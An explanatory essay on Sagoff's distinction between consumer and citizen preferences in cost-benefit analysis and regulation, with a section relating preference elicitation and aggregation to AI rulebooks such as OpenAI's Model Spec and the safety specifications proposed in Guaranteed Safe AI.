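# Citizen preferences and consumer preferences as inputs to public rules and AI specifications

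## How individual preferences are turned into public rules

A person can hold both a consumer preference and a citizen preference about the same matter. A consumer preference is what they want for themselves, and it shows in their purchases and in their answers to questions about personal benefit. A citizen preference is the public rule they think is right or best for the community. The two often agree, but when they don't, a person can buy one thing and vote for another.

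In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, a 1981 law-review article, the philosopher Mark Sagoff described how his own private choices conflicted with his political ones. He had stopped buying mixers in returnable bottles because returning them was a bother, but he was urging his state senator to outlaw the disposable bottles he now bought. He loved his car and hated the bus, yet he voted for candidates who wanted to tax petrol to fund public transport. He had saved fifty dollars by getting a couple of tickets fixed, then helped vote the corrupt judge out at the next election.

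Suppose the state senator now has to decide whether to ban disposable bottles. Sagoff's shopping is evidence that he prefers disposables, and his letters are evidence that he wants them banned. The senator must choose which evidence to base the rule on. Anyone who writes a rule on the public's behalf makes the same choice, if only by default, when deciding whether to collect records of what people buy or their opinions about what the rule should be.

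The most developed procedure for turning individual preferences into public rules is cost-benefit analysis, in which a policy passes if its total gains, valued in money, exceed its total losses. Sagoff recounts that in February 1981 President Reagan ordered US federal agencies to support every major new regulation with an analysis showing that its benefits to society outweighed its costs. He told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's own executive office, to review those analyses. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, traces the present duty to a 1993 order by President Clinton that requires agencies to assess the costs, benefits and other impacts of their major regulations.

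### The steps of the analysis

An analyst first lists everything the policy would change, and for whom, compared with leaving things as they are. A limit on a pollutant might reduce illness and make a river cleaner, but it might also require factories to buy filters and raise prices for their customers. Some effects work against the rule's purpose, such as when factories switch to a substitute chemical with its own dangers. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024), allow analysts to count this added risk as either a cost or a negative benefit, as long as they are consistent and the choice doesn't change the net total.

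Next the analyst needs a money figure for each effect on each person. For someone who gains, the figure is willingness to pay, the most money that person would give up to obtain the change. For someone who loses, it is usually the least compensation that he or she would accept. Both have exact definitions. Write v(m, q) for how well off a person is with income m, where q is 1 if the town has a park and 0 if it has none. Willingness to pay for a new park is the amount W that solves

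v(m − W, 1) = v(m, 0).

After paying W, the person is exactly as well off with the park as he or she was without it. The compensation C for losing a park that already exists solves

v(m + C, 0) = v(m, 1).

The amount a person is willing to pay for something can't exceed what they have, but the amount they would demand as compensation for losing it has no such limit. A resident who would pay only $10 to gain a park may want $50 to give one up. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to ask what people would pay or what they would accept, which usually depends on what they already have a right to.

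These analyses use a yearly discount rate to give later effects less weight. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the 2023 edition of the circular, OMB's guidance on them, set the default rate at 2.0 percent, up from 1.7 percent in the draft. At 2.0 percent, a benefit of 100 ten years away counts as 82.

The analyst then adds up the figures and compares the total with the cost. For example, a town of three residents is considering a park that costs 90. The residents would pay 30, 20 and 10 for their own use of it. The total is 60, 30 short of the cost, so the analyst rejects the park.

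All three residents want the park to some degree, but only the total affects the result. That total covers what they want "for their own use." They may also have views on whether a town ought to have a park, but nobody has asked them about that yet.

### The potential-compensation test

The potential-compensation test, or Kaldor–Hicks criterion, is the usual justification for counting a sum above the cost in a policy's favour even though some people may end up worse off. A change passes the test if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead.

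If the park's price drops to 45 and the town charges each resident 15, the first resident, who values the park at 30, gains 15. The second values it at 20 and gains 5, and the third values it at 10 and loses 5. The two winners could give the third resident 5 and still keep 15 between them, so the park passes. At the original price of 90, each resident would pay 30. The first would break even and the others would lose 10 and 20, so nobody would gain anything that could compensate them. Splitting the bill differently wouldn't help, because the three residents can pay at most 60 in total before one of them is worse off.

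The test requires only that the winners could compensate the third resident, so the cheaper park passes even if she never receives her 5. If they did pay her, the change would meet a stricter standard, the Pareto improvement, under which at least one person gains and nobody loses. Very few regulations would meet this standard, since almost any rule leaves someone worse off.

The figures that enter the test depend on income. Suppose the three residents earn 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 a month, and each would pay one percent of a month's income for the park, which gives 30, 20 and 10. The three care about the park equally, measured by the share of income they would give up, but the first resident's preference counts three times as much as the third's. If the third resident's income rises to 5,000 and she still offers one percent, she would pay 50. The sum becomes 100, and the park passes at its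 original price of 90, though nobody's taste for parks has changed. The legal scholar Richard Posner, quoted by Sagoff, wrote that in a system that aims at maximum wealth, the only preference that counts is "one that is backed up by money".

Analysts can adjust for this with distributional weights, which multiply each person's figure by a number that is higher for poorer people. If the weights are inversely proportional to income, with a weight of 1 at an income of 2,000, the third resident's 10 is doubled and the first resident's 30 is reduced by a third, so all three figures become 20. Analysts would need to apply the same weights to the charges each resident pays. Xie reports that the 2023 edition of Circular A-4 kept its draft's recommendations for using such weights. The Trump administration rescinded that edition early in 2025 and returned to the 2003 edition.

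### Where the figures come from

Clean air and similar goods are not sold directly, so analysts look for markets in which people pay for them indirectly. If two houses are alike except that one stands beside a park, the difference in their prices is an estimate of what buyers will pay to live near it. If visitors spend money and a day's leave to reach a lake, they value the visit at no less than the money and time they gave up. Analysts use wages to estimate the value of reducing a risk of death. Suppose that roofers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year for an extra $1,000 a year. Ten thousand roofers then receive a total of $10 million for a risk that kills one of them on average. An analyst can use $10 million as the value of preventing one death when the risk falls on many people and nobody knows in advance who will die.

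Where behaviour leaves no trace, analysts turn to stated-preference surveys, which infer values from hypothetical choices or payments. The best-known form is contingent valuation. The interviewer describes a change (a cleaner lake, a new park), explains how people would pay for it, often through a tax, and asks whether the respondent would accept it at a given price. Different respondents get different prices. The share who agree falls as the price rises, and the average willingness to pay can be read off from the way it falls. In the three-resident town, everyone would say yes at 10, two would at 20 and one would at 30. Multiplying each step of 10 in the price by the share still saying yes gives

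10 × 3/3 + 10 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 = 20,

and three residents at an average of 20 make up the same 60 as before.

Surveys can also cover things that people never use. Sagoff applauded the Endangered Species Act although, as he said, he had no earthly use for the Colorado squawfish or the Indiana bat. If he would pay five dollars to keep the bat from dying out, those five dollars are existence value, which is what a person would pay for something to exist even though they will never use it. He doesn't travel to see the bat or pay extra for a house near its caves, so economists can't infer this value from his purchases, and a survey is almost the only way to estimate it. Economists and philosophers dispute whether such amounts belong in a cost-benefit analysis at all.

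Regulators mostly do without new surveys and price studies because they take time and money. According to EPA, US agencies estimate the monetary value of a regulation's benefits chiefly through benefit transfer, the reuse of values from earlier studies. The figure used for a new rule about one river may therefore come from a survey conducted years earlier about another river.

Turning individual preferences into public rules involves two operations, elicitation and aggregation. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state or reveal preferences or judgments, such as running surveys or inferring preferences from house prices and wages. An aggregation rule is the formula or procedure that turns many people's inputs into one decision. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, adds up the monetary values and approves any proposal with a total above zero, while a referendum elicits preferences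 by ballot and aggregates them by majority. The choice of elicitation procedure is separate from the choice of aggregation rule, and changing either can change the result.

### Rules for AI systems

Companies that build AI systems face both choices, because they write rules of their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document in which the company behind ChatGPT sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec contains a fairly small number of hard rules that no user or outside developer can override, such as the rule against helping someone make a bomb. Most of these are prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophic or direct physical harm, lawbreaking and similar outcomes. A larger set of defaults applies unless someone asks for something else, so a user who wants to be mocked can ask for that. The Model Spec also directs the model to write a business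 plan for a tobacco company when asked, without first demanding an ethical justification.

People who smoke, people who have lost relatives to smoking and people who own tobacco shares might all want different things. OpenAI's view is that a more intelligent model would not resolve such disagreements, because many of these questions have no answer that everyone could accept, and intelligence alone does not settle how to trade one value against another. The company therefore collects input. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had gathered views from more than 1,000 people around the world, turned them into guidelines, and updated the Model Spec after internal review. Gathering the views was the elicitation step, and the aggregation rule, so far as there was one, included the judgment of OpenAI's own staff.

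AI developers also have to deal with disagreement when they train models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of several outputs they prefer, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. In constitutional AI, people supply high-level principles instead. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper, argues for handling disagreement in both methods with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's rankings or votes into one decision.

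Some researchers want part of the rulebook written much more strictly, as a safety specification. This is a precise statement of what an AI system must and must not do, and in its strictest form it is a mathematical condition that can be checked. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing such a specification with a world model and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin and to accept those with uses that promote health. The world model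 links molecular structure to disease, and the system has to verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

Somebody has to set that bound. A proof can't supply it, because a verifier can check a lax limit as easily as a strict one. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system, the specification encodes "societal risk criteria", which collective deliberation should ideally determine. These criteria can take the form of a societal risk curve, which plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill and is already used for nuclear power and aviation. To use invented numbers, a society might tolerate an accident that kills ten or more people once in a thousand years, but one that kills a hundred or more only once in a hundred thousand years.

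The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has paid for research into how to draw such curves for AI. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for work on the social side of a £59 million programme to build AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA is now funding six teams, with backgrounds ranging from economics and law to practical philosophy. The open problems in the call include how to help representative groups of people deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk, and which voting or bargaining methods could combine goals and risk tolerances that people cannot reconcile among themselves. The call lists "stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences" as what such methods must combine, without distinguishing the risks people would accept for themselves from the risks they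 think a society should allow.

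## Sagoff's argument that willingness to pay measures the wrong thing

People may accept risks for themselves that they would not let a company impose on their town. Sagoff watched officials overlook this difference at a meeting in Lewiston, New York, where the federal government had disposed of radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. Parents at the meeting had learned of leukaemia cases among local children. Officials from the state and from local companies answered that smokers take greater risks than people who live near waste sites. One speaker suggested that the residents would choose to live near the site if they knew the facts and could decide in a free market, and he told Sagoff afterwards that they were "neurotic".

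The residents wanted the truth about the danger and wanted someone to convince them that the sacrifice was legitimate, even if it served other people's interests. They had not asked what avoiding the danger was worth to them.

Sagoff's argument against settling such questions by willingness to pay has five steps:

1. People act in two roles. As consumers they try to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens they try to achieve what they think is right or best for the community.
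2. The roles can conflict, so that one person wants one thing as a consumer and the opposite as a citizen.
3. Willingness to pay records what the person wants as a consumer.
4. A citizen's view about a public rule claims to be correct, and other people can assess that claim only by looking at the reasons for it.
5. An analyst who puts a price on such a view therefore makes a category mistake, because he or she treats a claim that may be right or wrong as if it were a want that may be strong or weak.

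The Fatima article contains all of this except the name of the mistake, which comes from Sagoff's companion piece, *Economic Theory and Environmental Law* (1981).

### Two roles in one person

The traffic tickets show the conflict most clearly. Sagoff was happy to save fifty dollars, yet he later helped vote the corrupt judge out. He had not changed his mind or learned anything new in between. He also broke the speed limit but wanted the police to enforce it. He wrote that he had contempt for his consumer interests, although he acted on them.

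The bus example gives Sagoff's argument weaker support. Someone who wanted only emptier roads for himself could still drive to work and vote for a petrol tax, because giving up his own car would do almost nothing to clear the roads, while the tax would change what everybody does.

Economists had described the two roles before Sagoff did. In *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959), which Sagoff quotes, Richard Musgrave recounted a conversation with another economist, Gerhard Colm, who held that people spend their income as private individuals with personal wants but vote as political beings, each guided by "his image of a good society". Musgrave thought that social motives enter into both private and public wants. A person might favour spending on courts because it makes him safer, because his neighbours will think well of him, or because he feels he should contribute to other people's lives.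 Sagoff replied that which motive people act on depends on the situation. Someone may buy a holiday home while disapproving of the holiday-home industry for destroying wilderness. They buy the home as a consumer, but would probably respond as a citizen to a survey or ballot about the industry.

Stephen Marglin, in a 1963 article on how much a society should invest for the future, called the economic man and the citizen "for all intents and purposes two different individuals". He saw that this makes "optimal" ambiguous, since the policy that best satisfies people's market preferences may not best satisfy their political ones. Sagoff illustrates the difference with an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin. A person who may be dead in thirty years has good reason to give less weight to benefits that arrive then, but a society doesn't, because it will still have members. An analyst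 who bases the public discount rate on how individuals save will therefore build their mortality into a decision where it is irrelevant.

Marglin also noticed that one could use the conflict to argue for "authoritarian rejection" of the preferences people reveal in politics, in favour of those they reveal in the market. The suggestion is fair, because the inconsistency between a person's two sets of preferences doesn't show which set a government should follow. The state senator who has both Sagoff's shopping receipts and his letters about disposable bottles could follow the receipts and ignore the letters. To rule that out, Sagoff needs to give a reason why the letters, rather than the receipts, should decide a public rule.

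### Pricing a conviction

Purchases don't show what people want as citizens. Sagoff asks his readers how much they spent last year to preserve open space, and how much on pizza and petrol. His companion article describes a few acres of Californian dunes that were home to an endangered butterfly, Lange's metalmark, and also popular with dirt bikers. An economist would ask whether the bikers would pay more to use the dunes than butterfly lovers would pay to protect them. The Endangered Species Act kept the US Fish and Wildlife Service from asking any such question, and the agency simply acquired the land for the butterfly.

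Economists can measure more than purchases, though. Sagoff describes an experiment in which three University of Wyoming economists showed people photographs of the American Southwest, some clearer than others, and asked how much they would pay to preserve the visibility in the clearer ones. Economists could use the same method to put a price on a person's belief that the nation ought to keep its wilderness unspoiled. Arthur Maass, who also distinguished the two roles, was confident that institutions would some day draw out community-minded answers and measure them alongside everything else. Sagoff calls this the strongest version of the view he opposes.

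Willingness to pay records only consumer preferences when it is measured from market data. Sagoff accepts that surveys can also put a price on convictions, but he objects to the practice, partly on practical grounds. If the average environmentalist would pay a dollar or two to protect pelicans, and there are millions of environmentalists, the total will be large enough to justify almost any law that favours pelicans. The result depends on whose convictions the analyst decides to price, and Sagoff notes that nobody was pricing the convictions of people who disliked environmental rules.

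Sagoff's main objection is that pricing a conviction is a category mistake, which means treating something as if it belonged to one logical type when it belongs to another. It is false but meaningful to say that coal is white, whereas it makes no sense to say that the square root of four is white, because numbers don't have colours. Sagoff thinks an economist makes this kind of mistake by asking what people would pay for the opinions they defend in politics.

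Sagoff uses examples to argue that some questions have answers that money can't change. Three will never be the square root of six, he writes, however much people are willing to pay. He calls segregation a national curse and says that people's willingness to pay for it "does not make it better, but only us worse". He also quotes two economists who wrote that there is an optimal number of abortions, and that opponents could end abortion altogether by paying more than anyone would pay to have one. Sagoff answers that the case for abortion has to stand on its merits. His argument rests on an idea he takes from Kant, that a person judges values as a member of a community, where others can ask for reasons and find them good or bad.

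"Category mistake" is too strong a name for the error Sagoff identifies. A category mistake assigns a property to something that can't have it, such as a colour to a number, but people can say how much they would pay to see a policy adopted. Sagoff points out that nobody asked Milton Friedman how much he would pay for his proposal to give parents school vouchers. The question would have been odd, but Friedman could have answered it, and Sagoff agrees that the answer would measure how strongly Friedman held his belief. The mistake would be to treat the figure as evidence that vouchers were a good idea.

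Sagoff accuses analysts of using a method in which the people willing to pay most "have the right view". But an analyst needn't believe that, any more than a clerk who counts ballots has to believe that the winners are right. The analyst may claim only that adding up what people would pay is a workable way to settle a dispute among people who will go on disagreeing. Critics can still object that rich people's opinions will weigh more than poor people's, and that a silly opinion will count for as much as a sensible one if its owner would pay the same. These are objections to the method's fairness and wisdom, and an economist can argue about them without having made a mistake in logic.

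### Whether a statute may demand more safety than is efficient

Sagoff was writing while US courts were deciding whether Congress could tell an agency to ignore cost-benefit analysis. President Reagan's cost-benefit order of February 1981, Executive Order 12291, applied only "to the extent permitted by law", so its reach depended on existing statutes. *A Better Calculus for Regulators* (2017) notes that a presidential order of this kind has applied to executive agencies ever since.

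The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to set limits on toxic substances that ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after exposure throughout a working life. Feasibility is a different test from efficiency. Suppose a limit costs an industry $300 million a year, and its workers would pay $100 million a year for the protection. The limit is inefficient by $200 million a year, but it is still feasible if the industry can afford it.

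The earlier of the two court cases Sagoff discusses concerned benzene, a carcinogen with no known safe level. In 1977 the Secretary of Labor cut the amount permitted in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The American Petroleum Institute challenged the new limit, arguing that its benefits to workers did not equal its costs to industry. The Secretary answered that the law required the limit. A federal appeals court struck it down, and in July 1980 the Supreme Court upheld that decision on narrow grounds, with the justices divided over the role economics should play. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, complained that American workers would have to return to politics "to win a victory" they had already won in 1970.

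A year later the Court ruled the other way in a case about cotton dust in textile mills. The manufacturers had again argued that the costs of a strict limit exceeded its benefits. After Reagan's order, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had written the limit, asked the Court to wait while it did the cost-benefit analysis the industry wanted. The Court refused. On 17 June 1981 it held, five to three, that standards under the 1970 Act need no such analysis, because Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and chosen to put safety first, limited only by feasibility.

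The cotton-dust ruling supports Sagoff on a question of authority. A legislature may demand more safety than is efficient, and an agency may not use a cost-benefit calculation to weaken that demand. The Court didn't say that Congress's choice was wise, and the ruling, as Sagoff reports it, wouldn't stop Congress from passing a statute that requires a cost-benefit test.

The 1970 Act is less useful as evidence of what citizens think is right. Sagoff calls it a victory for the labour unions, and a mill worker who wants clean air wants it for himself. Laws that protect species and distant wilderness fit his argument better, since few of their supporters benefit personally. Sagoff cites a poll in which 42 percent agreed that environmental standards could not be too high and that improvements must continue regardless of cost. But the respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the poll can't show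 how much they would have given up for those improvements.

### Debate ending in a vote

Sagoff accepts a role for markets and for considering costs. He leaves it to markets to settle how many yo-yos and frisbees to make, and whether pens should have black or blue ink. He also accepts cost-effectiveness analysis, which takes a goal as given and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. Once a legislature has set a benzene limit of one part per million, an economist can properly report that one ventilation system would achieve it for half the price of another. Sagoff thinks it foolish to base policy only on the hope of a "natural" and "safe" world. In his companion article, he allows that cost-benefit analysis may usefully inform a political decision, as long as it doesn't replace that decision.

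Sagoff writes that nobody has devised a better way to balance efficiency against moral, cultural and aesthetic values than "legislative debate ending in a vote". He prefers debate because it can change people's values, whereas cost-benefit analysis deals only with the values they already hold. Cost-benefit analysis also, in his view, limits a dispute to people with a stake they would pay for. Suppose a company wants to build a shopping centre outside a town and a local group objects. An analyst would price what each side wants and recommend accordingly. In a democracy, the losing side can find a public issue in the dispute, such as a rare fish, and take it to the press, the legislature and the courts. The process may take so long that the shopping centre never opens. Sagoff admits that this may be grossly inefficient, but says it is what democratic government is about.

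Sagoff's own examples weaken the case for ending deliberation with a vote. A majority vote would not make three the square root of six, and legislatures wrote segregation into law. A vote counts people as cost-benefit analysis counts dollars, and neither method takes account of anyone's reasons. Sagoff can defend voting on the grounds that legislators hear reasons before they vote, that each has one vote regardless of wealth, and that, as he accepts in a footnote, civil and political rights limit what a majority may do. These points make voting a fairer way to combine opinions than adding up money, but they don't guarantee that the majority will be right.

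### Whether economists must price their own belief

Sagoff also asks why economists think that the opinions opposed to theirs "deserve a price and not a reply", an objection he returned to for years. Economists believe that society ought to be efficient, and they defend this belief with arguments. Nobody asks them what they would pay to see it put into practice, yet they ask workers and environmentalists what they would pay for what those groups believe in.

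The natural reply to Sagoff is that a decision procedure is not one of its own inputs. Election officials count the votes for each candidate, and nobody objects that belief in elections is not on the ballot. Sagoff himself does not ask legislators to vote, before each vote, on whether voting should settle the matter. If analysts tried to price their own belief in efficiency, they would have to compare that price with the prices of rival beliefs, and so would already be using the disputed method.

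This means economists don't apply a double standard when they price opinions about a particular project. If one resident thinks the town ought to have a park and another disagrees, an analyst can count both opinions without counting his own opinion about how to count. But someone still has to justify the procedure, and can only do so by giving reasons. Economists who defend efficiency therefore already accept that people can settle at least one question about public policy by argument.

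Some of the people analysts survey dispute whether adding up what people would pay is the right way to decide. A union that says no employer may trade a worker's health for output wants safety decided without that sum. Its claim competes with the economist's belief in efficiency. An analyst who prices the union's claim and adds it to the total has assumed that the economist is right, and Sagoff's objection holds against this practice.

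An economist might answer that an elected president chose the procedure when he signed the order. This is reasonable, but it makes the authority of cost-benefit analysis depend on politics, as Sagoff wanted.

### Kelman and the economists who answered him

Steven Kelman, a Harvard scholar then working at the Federal Trade Commission, reached similar conclusions in the magazine *Regulation* the same year. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), he treats the method as a form of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction. He imagines an explorer whose friend, dying in the Arctic, makes him promise to come back in ten years and light a candle on the spot. Nobody else knows of the promise. The trip would be very inconvenient and benefit no one, so a utilitarian would have to call it wrong.

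Kelman objects to counting the explorer's satisfaction at having done the right thing as a benefit, because the calculation was supposed to determine what the right thing is. Counting such feelings would also mean that whether a lie was wrong could depend on whether the liar felt guilty about it. The same problem arises whenever an analyst counts people's moral discomfort at a policy as one of its costs.

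Kelman comes closest to Sagoff when he discusses prices taken from private behaviour. Some of his complaints are technical. For example, a house under a flight path sells at a discount, but the people who buy it are those who mind noise least, so the discount understates what quiet is worth to everyone else. His larger complaint is that people may want public decisions to be better than their private ones. A person may sometimes show racial prejudice and still support laws against discrimination. People who take foolish risks every day may want their government to treat life with a reverence they don't show themselves. Kelman calls the public preferences "higher" and the private ones "lower".

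This avoids the difficulty with the category mistake, because Kelman doesn't need the two preferences to belong to different logical types. It also answers Marglin: the senator should rely on a person's letters and ignore their receipts if that person would want him to, and Sagoff, who has contempt for his own consumer interests, plainly would. But this works only for people who rank their preferences in that order. Someone who thinks he shows off when he votes might trust his shopping as the more honest guide to what he wants.

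*Regulation* printed several replies in its next issue. James DeLong, in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), denied that analysts have to be utilitarians. He wrote that they use money because they need a common measure when a choice forces them to compare unlike things. Kelman had defended the right of people with asthma not to suffer for the sake of somewhat higher living standards. DeLong asked him to compare a clean-air rule that keeps one asthmatic from having to leave town but eliminates 1,000 jobs with a rule that keeps 1,000 asthmatics in town but eliminates one job. The right at stake is the same in both, but hardly anyone would judge the two rules alike, so an appeal to rights that leaves out the numbers is incomplete.

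The MIT economist Robert Solow suggested that Kelman read "willingness to sacrifice" wherever he saw "willingness to pay". He argued that the cost of a good thing is whatever other good thing people give up for it, and that a government choosing between hospital beds and preventive treatment is trading lives for lives. Solow conceded that what a political community would sacrifice "may be badly measured" by adding up what individuals would sacrifice in private, but he called this at worst an error of technique.

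Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission, Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito, made the same argument about car safety. They wrote that if consumers want the government to set a stricter standard than they would choose for themselves, any objective way of finding out how strict would itself be part of cost-benefit analysis. So Solow and these three could accept that people hold citizen preferences and still propose to measure them. They would only have to change the survey question from what a person would pay for a safer car to what that person would have the country give up for safer cars. Kelman's argument about higher and lower preferences doesn't rebut this, since such a survey would record the higher ones. Sagoff can reply that even a well-designed question of this kind measures how much people want a rule but not whether they have good reasons for it.

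Butters, Calfee and Ippolito also argued that refusing to calculate can lead to more deaths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one safety programme saves a life for every $1 million spent and another saves a life for every $20 million. Moving $20 million from the second programme to the first would save twenty people and lose one, a net gain of nineteen. This is a strong argument against Kelman's distaste for measurement, but not against Sagoff's position, because comparing lives with lives doesn't require putting a price on them. The cost-effectiveness analysis that Sagoff accepts would give the same result.

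Comparison becomes harder when the things compared are different, as with DeLong's asthmatics and jobs. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis say that officials price such things whether they admit it or not. If they spend $1 billion on a rule that saves 100 lives, they have in effect valued each life at $10 million or more. Kelman replies that this figure can be worked out only after the officials have weighed the case and decided, so it played no part in their decision. He fears that setting the figure beforehand would lower the value of what it measures, just as praise is worth little when somebody has paid for it. He is right about the order of events, but an official who learns afterwards that one rule cost $10 million per life saved and another $500 million should still explain the difference.

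### Beliefs and benefits

In *Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics*, Sagoff (1994) restated his case using interviews in which economists had asked people why they answered contingent valuation surveys as they did. In 1981 he had objected that markets measure the preferences people have as consumers and leave out those they have as citizens. He now argued that surveys about nature often do measure citizen preferences, but that economists mistake the answers for statements about the respondents' own welfare.

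In *At the Monument to General Meade* (2000), Sagoff describes a seminar he gave at Gettysburg College, near the Civil War battlefield. The National Park Service was planning a $40 million visitor centre with a 500-seat food court, not far from where Lincoln gave the Gettysburg Address. To provoke the class, Sagoff proposed going further and auctioning the battlefield to the highest bidder, perhaps Disney. A student objected that the Park Service ought to honour what the soldiers did there. Sagoff offered to find out how much she would pay for that, so that a survey could take her welfare into account. She replied that she was talking about what society ought to do, not about her own welfare.

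Her objection bears on the definition of willingness to pay. Write v(m, q), as before, for how well off she is with income m, where q is now 1 if the Park Service restores the battlefield and 0 if it builds the food court. Her willingness to pay for restoration is the W that solves

v(m − W, 1) = v(m, 0).

If restoration makes no difference to her own well-being, then v(m, 1) = v(m, 0), and W is zero. But suppose she would willingly give $20 to a restoration fund because she thinks it is right. The analyst can enter zero, which follows the definition but discards her opinion. Or the analyst can enter 20, but then v measures how much she favours an outcome, for any reason, rather than how well off she is.

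Economists who enter the 20 have widened what they call utility, and Sagoff sees three difficulties with this. First, it makes their justification circular. They used to say that governments should satisfy preferences because doing so makes people better off. If being better off just means having one's preferences satisfied, it is no longer a reason to satisfy them. This is a good argument against economists who appeal to welfare, but it doesn't work against Butters, Calfee and Ippolito. They had said that a democratic government should act as the agent of its citizens, and an agent can carry out people's wishes whether or not they benefit.

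Another old charge is that economists would have to price their own convictions too. The distinction between a procedure and its inputs answers this charge to the same extent as it did in 1981, but Sagoff's remaining point is harder to answer. If a survey can price a moral opinion about wilderness, it can also price one about how a society should share out its income, a question economists usually say their method can't judge. Suppose one person earns 3,000 a month and thinks taxes on the rich are unjust, while two people earn 1,000 each and think them just. If all three would pay one percent of a month's income to have their way, the analyst records 30 against the taxes and 20 in favour.

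## Whether consumer and citizen preferences are two different things

The high earner who would pay 30 to get rid of the taxes may think they are unjust, or he may just want to keep his money. The analyst records 30 either way. Sagoff's distinction ought to separate these two possibilities, but he draws it in several ways. He first distinguishes people pursuing their own good from people pursuing the community's. He then illustrates the difference with purchases and votes, calls consumer preferences wants and citizen preferences judgments, and expects people to settle judgments by debate. These distinctions coincide in his examples but not in many other cases.

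### Six contrasts in one phrase

People can act for themselves or for others, whether they are shopping or voting. Munger, in *Citizen or Consumer*, a 2015 contribution to a debate about voting, points out that shoppers pay more for fair-trade products because they believe workers benefit, and that people recycle although it takes time. But the mill workers who wanted clean air could have voted for it purely for their own sake.

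A preference about other people needn't be a judgment about what is right. A football fan wants a team of strangers to win, but she doesn't think justice requires it. A claim for one's own benefit can also be more than a want. If an employee says her firm owes her a month's overtime, other people can check the claim against her contract. Keat (1994) argues in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* that even ordinary purchases usually rest on judgments. People buy things because they think doing so will improve their lives, and a friend may be able to convince them otherwise.

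Some survey respondents refuse to put any price on a clean river, and Keat shows that they do not always refuse as citizens. One person may refuse because the river matters to her own life in a way that no purchase could replace, just as she would refuse to price a friendship. Another may refuse because he thinks that polluting the river is wrong, whether or not he ever sees it, and only he is making a judgment about what the community should do.

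The source of the money is separate from the motive for spending it. Someone can give $20 of her own income to restore a battlefield she will never visit, and a councillor can vote to spend tax money on resurfacing her own street. Whether people act alone or under an arrangement that binds everyone can also vary independently of the other contrasts. Ten households on a private road might sign a contract that binds them all to share repair costs, though each cares only about its own car, while a person who refuses to fly on principle binds nobody else.

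Finally, consumer choices can be more carefully considered than votes, although people sometimes describe consumer preferences as first reactions and citizen preferences as considered views. Many families spend months choosing a house and a few seconds choosing a county treasurer. Thinking for longer may also make a selfish person better informed without making them less selfish.

A vote, a donation or long reflection may be evidence that someone judges a rule right for the community, but people can do any of these things without making that judgment.

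### One selfish ordering, two choices

The gap between what people buy and what they vote for has a well-known explanation that doesn't depend on people having separate citizen preferences. Suppose that ten people share a street. Returning a bottle takes time and trouble that the person values at 3, and it makes the street cleaner, which is worth 1 to each of the ten, including that person. Economists call the cleaner street a public good. Lewinsohn-Zamir's *Consumer preferences, citizen preferences, and the provision of public goods* defines a public good as one that each person can enjoy without reducing anyone else's enjoyment, and from which it is impossible or impractical to exclude people who haven't paid.

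Suppose each of ten residents has one bottle. Each bottle returned gives every resident a benefit of 1, but returning it reduces the returner's own payoff by 3. If k of the other nine residents return theirs, a resident gets (k + 1) − 3 = k − 2 by returning hers and k by throwing it away, so she is better off by 2 if she throws it away, whatever the others do. All ten reason in the same way, so nobody returns a bottle and each ends up with zero. A law that makes everyone return their bottles would leave each of them with 10 − 3 = 7.

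| What happens | Her gain |
|---|---|
| The other nine return their bottles and she doesn't | 9 |
| Everyone returns a bottle | 7 |
| Nobody returns one | 0 |
| She alone returns one | −2 |

This is a single, entirely selfish ordering. At the shop she chooses between the bottom two rows, so she throws the bottle away, but in a vote on the law she chooses between the middle two, so she supports it. She is a free rider, meaning she would like to enjoy a public good without contributing to it, and she supports the law because she would lose that good if everyone did the same.

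Marglin inferred that people have two inconsistent sets of preferences because their market choices conflict with their political ones. The bottle example shows that this inference fails, because the market and politics offer people different options. But the example doesn't support having the state senator rely on shopping receipts. The receipts would suggest that a clean street is worth too little to act on, even though each resident would gain 7 from the law. Even if every voter were selfish, the senator would learn more from their letters than from their receipts.

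The law looks easy to justify in this example because everyone gains from it. Suppose instead that only six of the ten people care about litter. Those six gain 7 each, while the other four lose 3 each. The net gain is 42 − 12 = 30, so the law passes the potential-compensation test, but it forces four people to contribute to something they don't want. In *Public goods and government action*, Anomaly argues that justifying government provision of public goods always requires moral judgments about the proper limits of government power, as well as economic judgments about what markets can do. A voter deciding whether to impose the law on the four has to make that kind of moral judgment.

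### Which of Sagoff's cases survive

Free riding explains several of Sagoff's conflicts. A selfish driver would like to speed while the police make everyone else slow down. If he can't, he may still prefer enforcement that catches him too over roads where everyone speeds. Support for a petrol tax can come from wanting emptier roads. Sagoff's letters about disposable bottles fit the example above, although he says he wrote them to soothe his conscience, which a purely selfish person wouldn't have needed to do. The explanation shows that he could have behaved as he did without a conscience, but not that he lacked one.

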